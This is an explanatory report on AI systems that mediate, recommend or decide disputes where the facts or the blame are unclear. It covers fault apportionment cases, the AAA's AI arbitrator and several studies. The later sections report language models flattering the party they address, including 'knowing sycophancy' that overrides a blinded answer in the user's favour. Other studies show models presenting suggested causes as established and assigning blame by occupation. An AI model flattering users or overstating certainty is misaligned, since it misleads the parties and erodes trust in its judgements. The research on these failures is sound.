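# AI Adjudication of Disputes with Ambiguous Fault and Contested Facts

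## Disputes in which the facts or the blame are unclear

AI adjudication, broadly defined, is the use of AI systems to decide disputes between people or help people settle them. Much of it takes place within online dispute resolution, which means negotiation, mediation or decision through a digital platform. Some disputes are easy to resolve. For example, if the courier's own records show that a parcel never left the depot, the buyer gets a refund. Disputes are difficult when the parties give incompatible accounts or when both did something wrong.

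*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) describes a dispute as an unusually heated kind of negotiation. It centres on a perceived wrong. One side makes a claim, the other rejects it, and they disagree about the facts. The claimant asks for a remedy, such as money or an apology, and the respondent would have to provide it. A contested fact is something relevant to the outcome that the parties disagree about. Fault is conduct that fell short of what was required and contributed to the harm.

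### Three questions that run together

Deciding who was at fault in a dispute requires establishing what happened, whether the conduct was wrong, and how much each party's conduct contributed to the harm. Any one of these can be in doubt while the other two are clear.

Suppose two cars collide at a junction and each driver swears that the light was green. Nobody doubts that driving through a red light is wrong, or that whoever did so caused the crash. The only uncertainty is what colour the light was, and camera footage would settle that.

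Video footage does not always settle a dispute. Scientific American's *Video evidence and eyewitness accounts* recounts *Scott v. Harris*, which reached the US Supreme Court in 2007. Dashboard footage showed a police car ramming the back of a fleeing driver's car, and the crash left the driver paralysed. Lower-court judges watched the footage and found for the driver, one of them writing that he had posed little threat to the public. The Supreme Court watched the same footage and found for the officer by eight votes to one, though the dissenting justice thought the video confirmed the lower courts' view. When researchers polled 1,350 Americans about the video in 2009, most sided with the majority, but opinion divided sharply by race, income and attitude to social hierarchy. The disagreement was partly about fact, since how dangerous the driving was is partly a factual question, but better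 footage would hardly have settled whether the danger justified the ramming.

Doubt about contribution is the least familiar kind, and the UK Supreme Court's *Jackson v Murray and another* (2015) is an almost pure example. A 13-year-old girl got off a school minibus on a country road in fading light, stepped out from behind it and ran into the path of a car. The driver had seen the bus but kept going at about 50 mph, when a reasonable speed was between 30 and 40. By the final appeal, nobody challenged the findings of fact or the driver's negligence, and the judges rejected the argument that the girl had not been careless. The only remaining question was apportionment, the division of fault among those who contributed to a harm, which courts usually express in percentages. The trial judge put 90% of the fault on the girl, the first appeal court reduced her share to 70%, and the Supreme Court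 reduced it to 50%, though two of its five judges would have left it at 70%.

Lord Reed, writing for the majority, thought that even with better measurement no court could reach a "demonstrably correct" apportionment, because the two kinds of blame cannot be measured on the same scale. The driver broke a duty he owed to somebody else, while the girl neglected her own safety. A range of answers can therefore be legitimate, and an appeal court should step in only when the lower court's answer falls outside that range.

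Lay people's divisions of fault also follow only loosely from their other findings. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, taught 199 American mock jurors separate tests for lack of care, causation (would the harm have happened anyway?) and foreseeability. The jurors then read about accidental harms involving generative AI, such as a voice-cloning scam and the deletion of a company's data. They answered yes-or-no questions about each party's causal role and its duty and capacity to prevent the harm, and they divided the fault in percentages. Where a juror's own answers made one party more blameworthy than another, that party received at least as much fault as the other in 84.0% of pairs. Where the answers for two parties were identical, their shares were within ten points of each other in only 37.3% of pairs, compared with 26.9% if the shares had been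 shuffled at random. So once the other questions are settled, we know a good deal about who should bear more of the fault but rather little about how much more.

A decision is easier to challenge when it treats the facts, the wrongdoing and each party's contribution separately. Evidence can settle what happened, and a rule or a community's norms can settle whether it was wrong, but how much each party contributed is a judgement on which careful people may differ. If an adjudicator writes only that "the driver was 70% at fault", the losing party cannot tell which of these the adjudicator was unsure about, and so does not know whether to look for a witness or argue about the rule.

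### What a mediator, an arbitrator and a moderator may impose

A mediator is a neutral third party who helps the parties agree. The Singapore Convention, a United Nations treaty on settlements reached through mediation, defines a mediator as a third person "lacking the authority to impose a solution". The Convention's *SCM Handbook* contrasts mediators with arbitrators and judges, who have the power to decide.

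In one role-played session that Hale and Gratch recorded, a buyer played by an AI system complained of receiving the wrong basketball jersey. The seller, a human participant, replied that the buyer had misread the listing, and each had posted a hostile review of the other. A human mediator suggested a refund in exchange for the returned jersey. The seller agreed but also wanted an apology. The buyer refused, the seller then declined to keep negotiating, and the buyer walked away. The mediator had no authority to prevent this impasse (the end of a negotiation or mediation without agreement) and never had to find out who was right about the listing.

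An arbitrator is a neutral third party whom the parties have authorised to impose a binding decision, called an award. A judge's decision is also binding, but a judge's authority comes from the state and does not depend on the parties' consent. Neither can refuse to decide because the facts are unclear. If the evidence does not settle a point, legal rules determine which party loses on it.

A moderator is a person or system that enforces the rules of an online community or platform. Moderators can typically remove a post, lock a discussion or suspend an account. They do not normally order one member to compensate another, so they often do not need to assign percentages of fault. If both members broke the rules, the moderator can act against both. The decision depends mostly on whether the conduct was wrong.

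The same AI system could fill any of these roles. Its powers depend on what the parties or the platform have authorised.

### What a language model knows about a dispute

Most of the AI systems that people now try out on disputes are language models, which are programs trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and then trained further to follow instructions and answer questions. This training gives a model general knowledge, such as traffic rules or how hard it is to see an unlit bicycle at dusk, but no information about what happened at a particular junction on a particular evening. Unless somebody connects the model to other records, such as a platform's message logs or a camera, it normally has only what the parties typed or uploaded. Its designers may let it ask questions, but the same parties supply the answers.

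Lee (2026) notes in *The Authority Expectancy Effect in Multi-Party Conflict* that a model "cannot independently verify which account is accurate", so it has to reason from how the claims are structured and who makes them. The way a dispute is told can then matter as much as what happened. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) used a model to rewrite 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers to judge their private quarrels. Trivial edits changed 7.5% of the verdicts given by four models from 2024 and 2025, which is no more than those models' verdicts normally vary from one run to the next. Retelling the same conflict from a different point of view changed 24.3% of the verdicts.

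### The cyclist's case

In a hypothetical case, a car turns across a cyclist's path at dusk. The cyclist's loss is $10,000, and the driver has none. Both agree that the cyclist had no light, but they disagree about whether the driver signalled before turning. Given the evidence, the probability that the driver did not signal is 60%.

| What happened | Probability | Driver's share of fault | Cyclist's share of fault | Driver should pay |
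|---|---|---|---|---|
| The driver did not signal | 60% | 70% | 30% | $7,000 |
| The driver signalled | 40% | 20% | 80% | $2,000 |

The cyclist is the claimant and the driver the respondent. The payments follow from comparative negligence, the rule that reduces a claimant's compensation by the claimant's own share of fault. On either version, the cyclist was at fault for riding unlit at dusk. The driver was also partly at fault on either version, because signalling does not excuse a driver from looking, so a driver who signalled still bears 20%. The case takes these shares as given, although *Jackson v Murray* suggests that real judges would argue about them. Only one contested fact remains open, and the payment differs by $5,000 depending on how it is resolved.

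A probability of 60% means roughly that the driver would have failed to signal in sixty out of a hundred disputes with evidence of this quality. Whether that is enough for a finding against the driver depends on the standard of proof, which is how probable a fact must be before the decision-maker treats it as established.

### False certainty and false balance

A decision-maker in the cyclist's case can err by blaming one party when the evidence does not support it (false certainty) or by splitting the blame because deciding is hard (false balance).

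An arbitrator who is 60% confident that the driver failed to signal can decide for the cyclist without claiming false certainty, because the arbitrator has to reach a decision and can say that the driver probably failed to signal. It would be a mistake to write as though the failure were certain, or to base the finding on something that isn't evidence, such as the driver's occupation.

Language models are prone to both forms. *Not Until the Evidence Says So* (Bi, Wang and Ma, 2026) tested models on the files of real accident and defect investigations. The models could request evidence over several turns, and then had to either close the case with a cause or leave it open and name what was missing. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash identified the right cause in 84% of the test cases. Yet according to another model that graded the answers, 91% of them presented something as established that the evidence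 only suggested. Gemini also closed 17 of the 41 cases that the official investigators had left undetermined. In one of these, a small aircraft had failed to climb and hit trees, and Gemini closed the case even though it wrote that the precise mechanical reason could not be determined.

Giving models a verdict for mixed evidence does not prevent them from picking a side. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) offered models the verdicts "conflicting" and "not enough evidence", told them not to force mixed evidence into one direction, and showed them three examples. On 150 claims that a fact-checking dataset labels as conflicting, four models still picked a side 21.3% to 48.0% of the time. Nobody has independently checked those labels, so the exact rates are somewhat uncertain. More troublingly, when two of the models were asked afresh whether the evidence was two-sided, they answered yes for about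 two thirds of the claims on which they had just taken a side, so they could often identify a conflict that their verdicts did not reflect.

Models show much the same habit in legal tasks. *Know Your Limits* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, reports that models tend to fill in missing information with unstated assumptions, although human annotators also disagreed about when a text supports a conclusion. In *Commit or Abstain* (2026), the task was to choose the legal holding, the ruling a court relied on, from a list that did not contain it. Most language models chose an answer anyway, some in more than four out of five cases.

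The wording of the question also affects how often models withhold a verdict. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva showed models a quarrel and let them reply freely, the models withheld a verdict in 21.0% of replies. Under two prompts that asked for a label, they did so in only 0.2% and 2.0% of replies, even though "more information needed" was one of the labels. Some false certainty therefore results from how people design the prompt.

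Some models assign fault based on details that are not evidence. Lee described two people with the same eye injury, each blaming the other. All six models treated the parties equally in all 200 runs, which was right, since nothing distinguished them. Lee then added that one was a surgeon and the other a painter. Two models' answers did not change and one's barely did, but the other three began to assign fault in many runs. Across all the models, 512 of the 523 unequal answers blamed the painter. The reasoning was that a painter might swing a brush, whereas a surgeon has steady hands, although nobody had mentioned a brush being swung.

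False balance looks more respectable because an even split resembles fairness. In the cyclist's case, it would mean dividing the fault equally and awarding $5,000, which is $2,000 too little if the driver did not signal and $3,000 too much if the driver did. Whether a $5,000 award is an example of false balance depends on the reason for it. Weighting the two possible awards by their probabilities also gives $5,000 (0.6 × $7,000 + 0.4 × $2,000), and a person who defends the figure on that ground has at least used the evidence.

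Courts have also made this mistake. In *Baker v Willoughby*, an earlier case recounted by the UK Supreme Court, a motorist hit a pedestrian after each had a clear view of the other for 200 yards. The trial judge put 25% of the blame on the pedestrian. The Court of Appeal raised this to 50%, apparently because it thought it impossible to differentiate between the two. The House of Lords restored the 25%. Lord Reid saw no presumption that the two were equally to blame, because someone walking at three miles an hour rarely endangers anybody else, while a motorist at speed may do terrible harm. In *Jackson v Murray*, by contrast, the majority split the blame equally after comparing the causes and the blame and finding the driver's part at least equal to the girl's.

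There is less evidence of false balance in language models, but another of Lee's experiments comes close to showing it. A student and a professor each claimed that the other had struck first. One had a bruised face and a medical report, and the other claimed a broken foot but had no document. When the student held the report, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra gave protective advice only to the student in 130 of 200 runs. When the professor held it, the same model advised both parties in 196 of 199 usable runs. Protective advice is not a finding of fault, and when two other models favoured one side, they mostly favoured whoever held the report. But GPT-5.6 Terra's even-handedness came from who the parties were, since the evidence was the same in both versions.

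Training a model to leave undetermined cases open can also make it leave open cases that the evidence settles. Bi and colleagues trained a small model on examples of careful investigation, and it learned to leave 93.5% of the undetermined cases open but closed only 44.9% of the cases in which the evidence established a cause. After further training that rewarded it for both closing the right cases and leaving the right ones open, the model left 85.4% of the undetermined cases open and closed 81.2% of the others.

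## Choosing whether the system mediates, recommends or decides

The harm a wrong finding does depends on the system's role. Suppose the system wrongly concludes that the driver signalled. If it is mediating, it may suggest too low a figure, which the cyclist can turn down. If it recommends an outcome, the cyclist can still refuse, although many people would take the recommendation as a forecast of what a court would do. If it decides, the cyclist receives $2,000 instead of $7,000.

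A recommendation can also go to a human decision-maker instead of the parties. The parties then cannot refuse it, and they depend on that person's willingness to disagree with the system.

### eBay, PayPal and the first automated complaints

Online dispute resolution began in the mid-1990s, when people started to buy things from strangers far away. Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy explain in *The Roles AI Is (and Should Be) Playing in Dispute Resolution* that courts and mediators were usually unavailable or impractical for small disputes between distant parties. eBay became a pioneer with a multi-tiered process that relied on automation.

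On eBay and PayPal, the payment service it then owned, a buyer with a complaint typically began by filling in a form. They chose the type of problem from a list (the item never came, or it did not match the description) and the remedy they wanted. The software passed the complaint to the seller and offered standard replies, such as a refund or proof of postage. If that failed, the two could exchange messages, and then either could ask the company to decide. Colin Rule, who ran the system from 2003 to 2011, has said that it handled more than 60 million disputes a year and that software closed about 90% of them without a human employee. Those figures measure the system's capacity but not how often the right person got the money.

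The conditions were unusually favourable. Most complaints involved small sums, and a refund to the wrong person could be recovered. The company already held the payment record and could often check the parcel's tracking number, so it could usually find the missing fact quickly. Buyers and sellers had accepted the platform's terms before they traded.

Ethan Katsh and Janet Rifkin, two early scholars of the field, called technology the "fourth party" to a dispute, alongside the two sides and the neutral third party. It may support the human neutral or replace them. Online processes have since spread to courts and tribunals, where they cover small claims, traffic cases, family disputes and evictions. But Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy find that most courts still avoid letting AI decide cases.

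### British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal

The Civil Resolution Tribunal, a public body in British Columbia, Canada, uses software mainly in the early stages of a dispute and leaves the decision to a person. It opened in 2016 with condominium disputes and later took on small claims of up to 5,000 Canadian dollars and some road accident disputes.

Someone with a problem starts with the Solution Explorer, a free online guide that provides legal information and template letters based on the user's answers to questions. It follows question paths that people wrote in advance, so it cannot invent an answer as a language model can. Some users solve the problem by sending a letter. The others can file a claim, and the tribunal then invites the parties to negotiate. If they cannot agree, a human case manager tries to help them settle. If that fails, a tribunal member decides, usually on written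 evidence, and the winner can enforce the decision like a court order.

The tribunal's role therefore changes as the dispute goes on. The Solution Explorer informs one person, who may have misdescribed the problem, and imposes nothing. Both sides get a chance to put their case before anyone can impose an outcome. Because the tribunal gets its power from legislation, it can decide a claim even if the respondent never replies.

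### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association is a not-for-profit organisation that administers arbitrations and mediations. On 3 November 2025 it opened its AI arbitrator to construction cases with two parties and no hearing (*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), this was the first time a major arbitral institution had deployed an AI tool to generate awards.

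The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) require both parties to agree to the AI-led process. The claimant agrees when filing online and pays $2,500, which covers the association's fees and the human arbitrator's pay. The respondent has ten business days to agree. If the respondent refuses, the association refunds the claimant, and a dispute already covered by one of its arbitration clauses goes to ordinary arbitration.

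Once both parties have agreed, the claimant files a statement with evidence and legal authorities, the respondent answers, and the claimant may reply, with ten business days allowed for each filing. The AI system summarises the claims, exhibits and law, and the parties check the summaries. Bridget McCormack, the association's president, told LawNext in *AAA Readies November Launch of AI Powered Arbitrator for Construction Disputes* (2025) that parties often feel a decision-maker has missed their most important arguments, and that this step lets them correct the system until they are satisfied. The check is a sensible safeguard against misreading, but it offers little protection against false submissions, because a driver who lied about signalling could still confirm that the summary matched their statement.

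The system then selects a human arbitrator from the American Arbitration Association's roster, who must disclose any conflict of interest. The arbitrator receives a timeline, an analysis of the main issues and a complete draft award, all linked to the supporting documents. The arbitrator may approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft before signing the award. After signing, the arbitrator can correct typing or arithmetic errors but cannot reconsider the outcome. According to the association's *AI Arbitrator* web page, the parties never see the draft or the issue analysis.

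Whether this system recommends or decides is debatable. Under the rules, both parties consent to the AI making a "preliminary decision", but the association insists on its website that only the human decides. Diana Didia, its chief technology officer, told LawNext that "the AI is issuing an award", which a human validates and signs. The draft is formally a recommendation to the arbitrator, but its actual role depends largely on how often arbitrators depart from it. In *AI Arbitration*, Gorer (2026) warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong, and fears that arbitrators could end up reviewing the system's reasoning instead of reasoning for themselves. The association could address much of this concern by publishing how often its arbitrators change the result in a draft.

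The parties can also agree at the start that the human arbitrator will issue only an advisory award, which neither side may cite in a later case. In March 2026 the American Arbitration Association (2026) added the Resolution Simulator, which gives a single party a simulated decision based only on that party's submissions. A company might use it to judge whether a construction claim is worth bringing. If a similar tool existed for road accidents, the cyclist could enter an account in which the driver never signalled and get an answer near $7,000, while the driver could enter the opposite account and get one near $2,000. Both might then be less willing to settle.

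### What the association's figures show

The association trained the system on more than 1,500 of its own construction awards, according to LawNext, though two arbitration lawyers writing in Law360 (2025) put the figure at about 1,400 cases. Experts then labelled further examples to refine it. Didia explained that construction awards usually include reasons, so the system could learn how an arbitrator gets from the evidence to a conclusion. A system trained on past awards learns to decide as those arbitrators did, and Gorer points out that it may also reproduce their tendencies, such as favouring certain contract clauses.

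Before the launch, the association tested the system on more than 1,000 simulated cases built from completed disputes, with arbitrators, lawyers and law students playing the parts. Arbitrators reported reviewing the case materials 30 to 50% faster than usual while staying confident in the outcomes. Such a test could also show how often the draft reached the same result as the real award, which would be more informative than the arbitrators' confidence, but LawNext doesn't report this figure.

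The claimed savings have changed somewhat. In September 2025 McCormack projected that the system would cut costs by 30 to 50% and time by 25 to 30%. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* (2025), a fact sheet from the following month, reports savings of at least 35% in cost and 20 to 25% in time from "early testing". The association's website now advertises savings of 35 to 45% in cost and 20 to 25% in time.

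The association has also projected that a typical small case will take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, as the law firm Akin Gump reports in *International Arbitration* (2026). That would be a cut of 40 to 50%, about twice the advertised saving. But under the association's own timetable, if the respondent takes ten business days to agree, the parties use all thirty allowed for their main filings and the arbitrator takes the five allowed for the award, the case lasts 45 business days, or nine weeks. Any time for the parties to comment on the summaries would add to that. The faster projection therefore seems to depend on the parties filing early.

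As of March 2026 the AI arbitrator had not issued its first award, partly because both parties have to agree to use it, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). The figures published in its first months therefore cannot have come from completed AI-led cases. Businesses filed almost 12,000 cases against one another with the American Arbitration Association in 2025, according to the *2025 AAA Annual Report*, so the lack of awards was not due to low demand for arbitration. There does not yet seem to be an independent evaluation of the awards, and in February 2026 Akin Gump was still waiting for more reliable data on how users perceive their quality.

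The association has nevertheless widened the scheme beyond construction cases to include two-party, documents-only commercial cases. Didia named disputes between insurers and healthcare providers as the next area, and Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports that the association eventually expects to reach consumer and employment cases. Those would be a much bigger step than commercial cases, because an employee often has to accept whatever arbitration clause comes with the job, whereas two building firms can bargain over how to resolve a dispute. Lawyers who represent workers already think employment arbitration favours employers.

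### Why it began with two parties and no witnesses

Documents-only construction disputes are attractive for a first attempt. The Law360 article describes them as typically low in value and fairly standardised, with well-developed contracts that suit structured analysis. Ordinary arbitration of these disputes can also cost more than the claim justifies.

The training data is another reason. In a documents-only case, the file contains essentially all the evidence the original arbitrator considered, so a system trained on both the file and the award can in principle connect them. After a hearing, the award may depend on how a witness answered a hard question, and the file may contain little record of that answer. The same lawyers see the shortage of similar case collections as an obstacle to expansion.

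The restriction excludes a large share of disputes with contested facts. In its 2025 fact sheet, the association answers "Not yet" to the question of whether the tool suits complex or subjective cases, and describes the first cases as ones "without live witnesses or complex factual issues". Quinn Emanuel reports that many practitioners doubt whether anyone can program a system to judge a witness's credibility, and treats the question as unresolved.

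However, a documents-only rule does not exclude every dispute over credibility. The cyclist and the driver could each file a signed statement, and the case would consist entirely of documents but still depend on whom to believe. The association can remove a case that does not fit its platform, but only if somebody notices the problem.

If a respondent never answers, they have not consented, so the AI-led process cannot start and the claimant needs an ordinary arbitration or a court. If a respondent agrees and then goes silent, the case continues, but the system and the arbitrator may consider only what the parties filed. The rules also allow the association to remove any case with more than two parties. Suppose a homeowner sues a builder over a leaking roof and the builder blames the roofer. Nobody can fairly divide the fault between builder and roofer without hearing from the roofer, who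 cannot give an account in a two-party process.

### A procedure for choosing the role

Five features of a dispute are usually enough to choose the system's role. Their order matters because the first two can rule out letting the system decide, regardless of the other three.

1. **The stakes.** Ask what a wrong decision would do to the person who loses. The sum in dispute is only a rough guide, since $2,000 is a minor expense to one person and two months' rent to another. If someone could lose a home, a livelihood or contact with a child, a human should hear the case and decide it.
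2. **Whether the outcome can be reversed.** A platform can refund a payment or restore an account. Nobody can put back a mature tree that a neighbour has cut down, or make a confidential letter private again. If the outcome is irreversible and the facts are in dispute, a human should decide before anything happens.
3. **Whether the missing facts can be obtained.** If a record would settle the point, the system should ask for it before doing anything else. If the answer depends on questioning a witness, or on ordering someone to hand over evidence, the case needs a human with the power to do so. If nobody can find out, the system can still help the parties settle, or recommend an outcome that makes the doubt plain.
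4. **Whether the parties have a continuing relationship.** Neighbours, business partners and separated parents should normally try mediation first. A ruling on last month's noise says little about next month's, while an agreement can cover both. Between strangers this reason for mediating falls away, and a recommendation may be quicker.
5. **Whether both parties consented.** The system should lead a binding decision only if both parties agreed to that role and each had a real chance to refuse. Without such consent, it can offer a recommendation, and either party can ignore it and use the ordinary route.

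The system can reasonably decide a dispute if the stakes are modest, the outcome is reversible, the relevant records are available, both parties have agreed, and a human will review the decision if the loser asks. Many of eBay's complaints were of this kind. If only some of these conditions hold, it is safer to give the system a role with less power. The law may also rule out a role that the parties would accept. In January 2026, for example, the California Senate passed a bill that would bar arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI.

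One objection is that this procedure reserves human attention for people with a lot to lose and sends everyone else to a machine. Gorer raises a similar concern about arbitration, where high-value disputes might keep extensive human deliberation while lower-value ones go to AI. Measuring the stakes by their effect on the loser partly answers the objection, because a small claim by a poor person may then qualify for human attention, but somebody still has to pay for it.

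McCormack, by contrast, believes that lower costs could let the association resolve ten times as many disputes as it does now, many of them for people who currently cannot afford the process. Without an AI-led route, a person with a $3,000 claim may have no realistic way to get a decision. That is a good reason to offer the route, but hardly a reason to make it compulsory. The strength of that reason depends on how accurate the decisions are, which the association's figures on speed and cost do not measure.

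### Choosing a role in the cyclist's case

The $5,000 that depends on the signal matters to both people but is unlikely to ruin either, and a later decision could require repayment. The first two features therefore allow the system to mediate, recommend or decide.

The third feature is urgent because many cameras record over old footage within days. The system should immediately ask both parties whether a car behind had a dashboard camera or a nearby shop filmed the junction. Clear footage of the indicator would show which of the two rows in the earlier table applies, and the parties would then need little more than the arithmetic. If no footage turns up and nobody else saw the car, the case depends on which of the two accounts is more credible.

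The cyclist and the driver are strangers, so they have no relationship to repair. They had no contract before the crash, and neither has consented to anything. The system should therefore make a non-binding recommendation to both at the same time. It could set out the $7,000 and $2,000 outcomes, explain why it puts the probability of no signal at 60%, and suggest their weighted average, $5,000, as a settlement. A cyclist who expects a court to believe her has some reason to hold out for $7,000, and she should know that the $5,000 is already discounted for the risk that the court won't.

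The cost of arbitration is another reason to settle. If the association's $2,500 fee applied to this case, it would equal half the amount in dispute, although an award can reallocate the costs. If the parties still want a binding decision, they could both sign an agreement to arbitrate. A human arbitrator should then question each of them about the signal before reading any draft.

### A case that should go straight to a human

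Suppose a landlord wants to evict a tenant and her two children after a kitchen fire. The landlord says the tenant left a pan on the stove. The tenant blames faulty wiring, which she says she reported twice.

The stakes alone are enough reason to send this case to a human. A wrong decision could make three people lose their home, and a successful appeal months later would not give it back if another family had moved in. Getting some of the missing facts also requires someone with authority, because an electrician has to inspect the wiring before the landlord repairs the kitchen, and a judge or tribunal member may have to order the landlord to wait. The tenant has not agreed to an AI-led process, and if she did, it would be hard to consider her agreement voluntary while her home is at risk.

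The parties' continuing relationship is no reason to delay the inspection for mediation, though a human mediator could help later, for example with a schedule for repairs. An AI system can help by putting the tenant's messages in date order or translating them. But it should not draft a finding on who caused the fire, because the judge would then come to the evidence with an answer already in mind.

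## Taking both accounts without favouring one side

One party nearly always reaches the system first. When a cyclist opens a claim for compensation, describes what happened and asks what she is owed, the model has only her account. It also has to judge the conduct of the person it is talking to, which people find hard to do frankly and language models also do badly.

### Why a model leans towards the person it calls "you"

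Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to side with its user regardless of the merits. It seems to come largely from training. Developers adjust a model towards the replies that people rate highly, and people tend to rate agreement highly whether or not they are right. A model that addresses one party as "you" and the other as "they" therefore has a cue, unrelated to the evidence, about which party to favour.

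Hearing one party first probably makes this worse. If the model has already sent the cyclist a sympathetic reply, that reply is in its context when the driver's account arrives, and language models tend to produce text consistent with what came before.

Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, measured how often models drop their criticism of a person when that person is the user. They took 200 posts from the Reddit forum of private quarrels that van Nuenen and Sachdeva also used. Seven models read each post twice, once as a third person's story to comment on and once as a message from the user. When a model had faulted the third person, it dropped the criticism of the user in 27.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) to 46.3% (Llama 3.3) of cases. Changes in the opposite direction were rare, at 4.0% for Llama and none for Claude. Some of the gap may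 come from the prompts, because the models were asked to comment on the third person's conduct, while the user's message included no request beyond whatever the post itself asked.

Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, avoided that problem by giving the same instruction every time. They used 1,000 conflicts from the same forum, each told once by the person the forum had cleared and once by the person it had blamed. They gave the model one account at a time and asked whether the teller was at fault. DeepSeek-V4-Flash cleared both tellers in 82.3% of conflicts through the API, the connection that software developers use, but in only 43.0% on its public chat site. ChatGPT-5.3 showed the opposite pattern, clearing both tellers more often on the chat site, by 24.2 percentage points. The researchers could not identify which features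 of the products caused these differences. A developer who tests a model through the API may therefore learn little about the chat service that the parties will use.

In the cyclist's case, a model with this habit would tell the cyclist, and then the driver, "You did nothing wrong." Both were partly at fault, so each would get bad advice and a reason to refuse a fair offer.

Models' verdicts are also least stable in cases of shared blame. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva reworded their forum posts, verdicts that blamed everybody or nobody changed 2.7 times as often as verdicts that blamed one person. Adding a line of self-defence such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here" made the models slightly more likely to blame the narrator, although it contained no new information about the quarrel.

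### What one-sided advice does to the parties

Many people will have discussed a dispute with a chatbot before it reaches any neutral system. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on the effects of such conversations, involving 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in an everyday quarrel and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own over eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to be either flattering or not.

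The flattering advice made people less willing to repair the conflict by apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing their own behaviour. Their willingness was 28% and 21% lower in the imagined quarrels and 10% lower in the real ones. They also became more certain that they were in the right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined quarrels and 25% in the real ones. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read unflattering advice apologised or admitted some fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattering advice.

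One likely reason is that the flattering replies seldom mentioned the other person or their point of view. Neither a colder, more machine-like tone nor telling people that the advice came from an AI system changed the effect. Participants often called the flattering chatbot "objective" or "fair", and in the experiment that measured this, people who thought their adviser was objective were swayed more. This is a particular danger for a dispute system because people will expect it to be neutral.

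Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with criticism and had no neutral condition, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more contrite. They had found that readers often took supposedly neutral replies as mild approval. The 10% figure is the best guide for real disputes. It is modest, but it followed a single conversation, and a mediator may face two parties who have each had several.

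### Sixty disputes told from both sides

Early evidence suggested that telling a model to be impartial would not be enough. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that eight models cleared 42% of the posters whom the Reddit forum had judged at fault, and that some kinds of flattery were hard to remove with either instructions or further training.

*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) reports a more tightly controlled test, using 60 disputes over matters such as an overhanging tree, dirty dishes, loans, inheritance and child custody. Each dispute had a fixed set of facts, told in two paragraphs, one from each party's point of view. The model always received both paragraphs in full, one labelled "my side" and the other "their side", and had to answer in a single word whether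 it sided with "You" or "Them".

Each dispute appeared in four versions, making 240 prompts in total. Each party was "me" in two versions, and each party's story came first in two. Nothing else in the text changed, so a model that decided on the merits would back the same party regardless of which one was "me".

Christian and Mazor tested two models, and both favoured one side. They measured this bias in logits, the natural logarithm of the odds that a model gives one answer over another. A shift of about 9.2 logits would take a model from being 99% sure that one party is right to being 99% sure that the other party is right. Calling a party "me" moved OpenAI's GPT-4.1 towards that party by 9.34 logits on average, and it moved Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, by 16.10. Qwen favoured the user in all 60 disputes. GPT-4.1 leaned against the user in a minority of them, but bias against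 some users does not make up for bias towards others.

Three different instructions failed to make the models impartial. One told the model not to be sycophantic or biased towards the user, another to ignore the fact that one party was the user, and another to answer as if it did not know which party was the user. Qwen still leaned towards the user by more than 11 logits under all three. GPT-4.1's lean shrank under most of the instructions but stayed between 2.5 and 6.6 logits. The instruction not to be sycophantic made it side against the user by 5.94 logits.

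Blinding, which means withholding information that should not affect the decision from the decision-maker, worked much better. Christian and Mazor gave each dispute to a fresh copy of the same model, replacing the labels "my side" and "their side" with random letters, such as "Person D's side" and "Person Q's side". They then showed the copy's answer to the original model, which still had information identifying the user, and asked it to decide. GPT-4.1 followed its blinded copy's answer in 79% of cases, and its remaining lean towards the user was much smaller than under any of the instructions alone.

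Some favouritism remained. GPT-4.1 followed the copy in 83% of cases when the copy had sided with the user, but in 76% when it had not. Christian and Mazor interpret this as knowing sycophancy, since the model had access to an unbiased answer and sometimes overrode it in the user's favour. Qwen's rates, 94% and 89%, differ in the same direction but are inconsistent with its reported overall rate of 85%. A dispute system can avoid this remaining bias by using the blinded copy's answer directly, without involving the model that can identify the user.

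Designers have to arrange the blinding themselves. When the models could consult a blinded copy, Qwen almost never did so for disputes, and the requests the models did send often left out information the copy needed.

The copy also has to start with an empty conversation. In a related experiment on yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, GPT-4.1 saw a full description followed by one without race or gender, and was asked to consider only the second. It stopped favouring particular groups, but its answers were further from a truly blind copy's (7.25 logits on average) than when it had read only the full description (3.85).

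Newer models have superseded both GPT-4.1 and this version of Qwen, so the sizes of these effects are weak evidence about current systems. Klem and Peters found that the tendency persists in later models. The experiment also did not settle whether the first story has an advantage, because Christian and Mazor averaged the results for the two orders and left that question to future work.

### Emotion, gender and status

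Replacing "me" with a letter is easy, but other cues are part of the accounts themselves and can shift blame even when the facts stay the same.

Li and colleagues gave their models a background note describing how the user had been feeling lately. Compared with no note, a note saying the user was lonely made the models 12.9 percentage points more likely on average to drop a criticism they had made when a third person behaved the same way. The increase was 10.3 points for distress and 7.8 for joy. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most sensitive, with increases of 17 to 25 points depending on the emotion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reacted little to the note, but its rate rose by 16 points when users wrote about their distress themselves.

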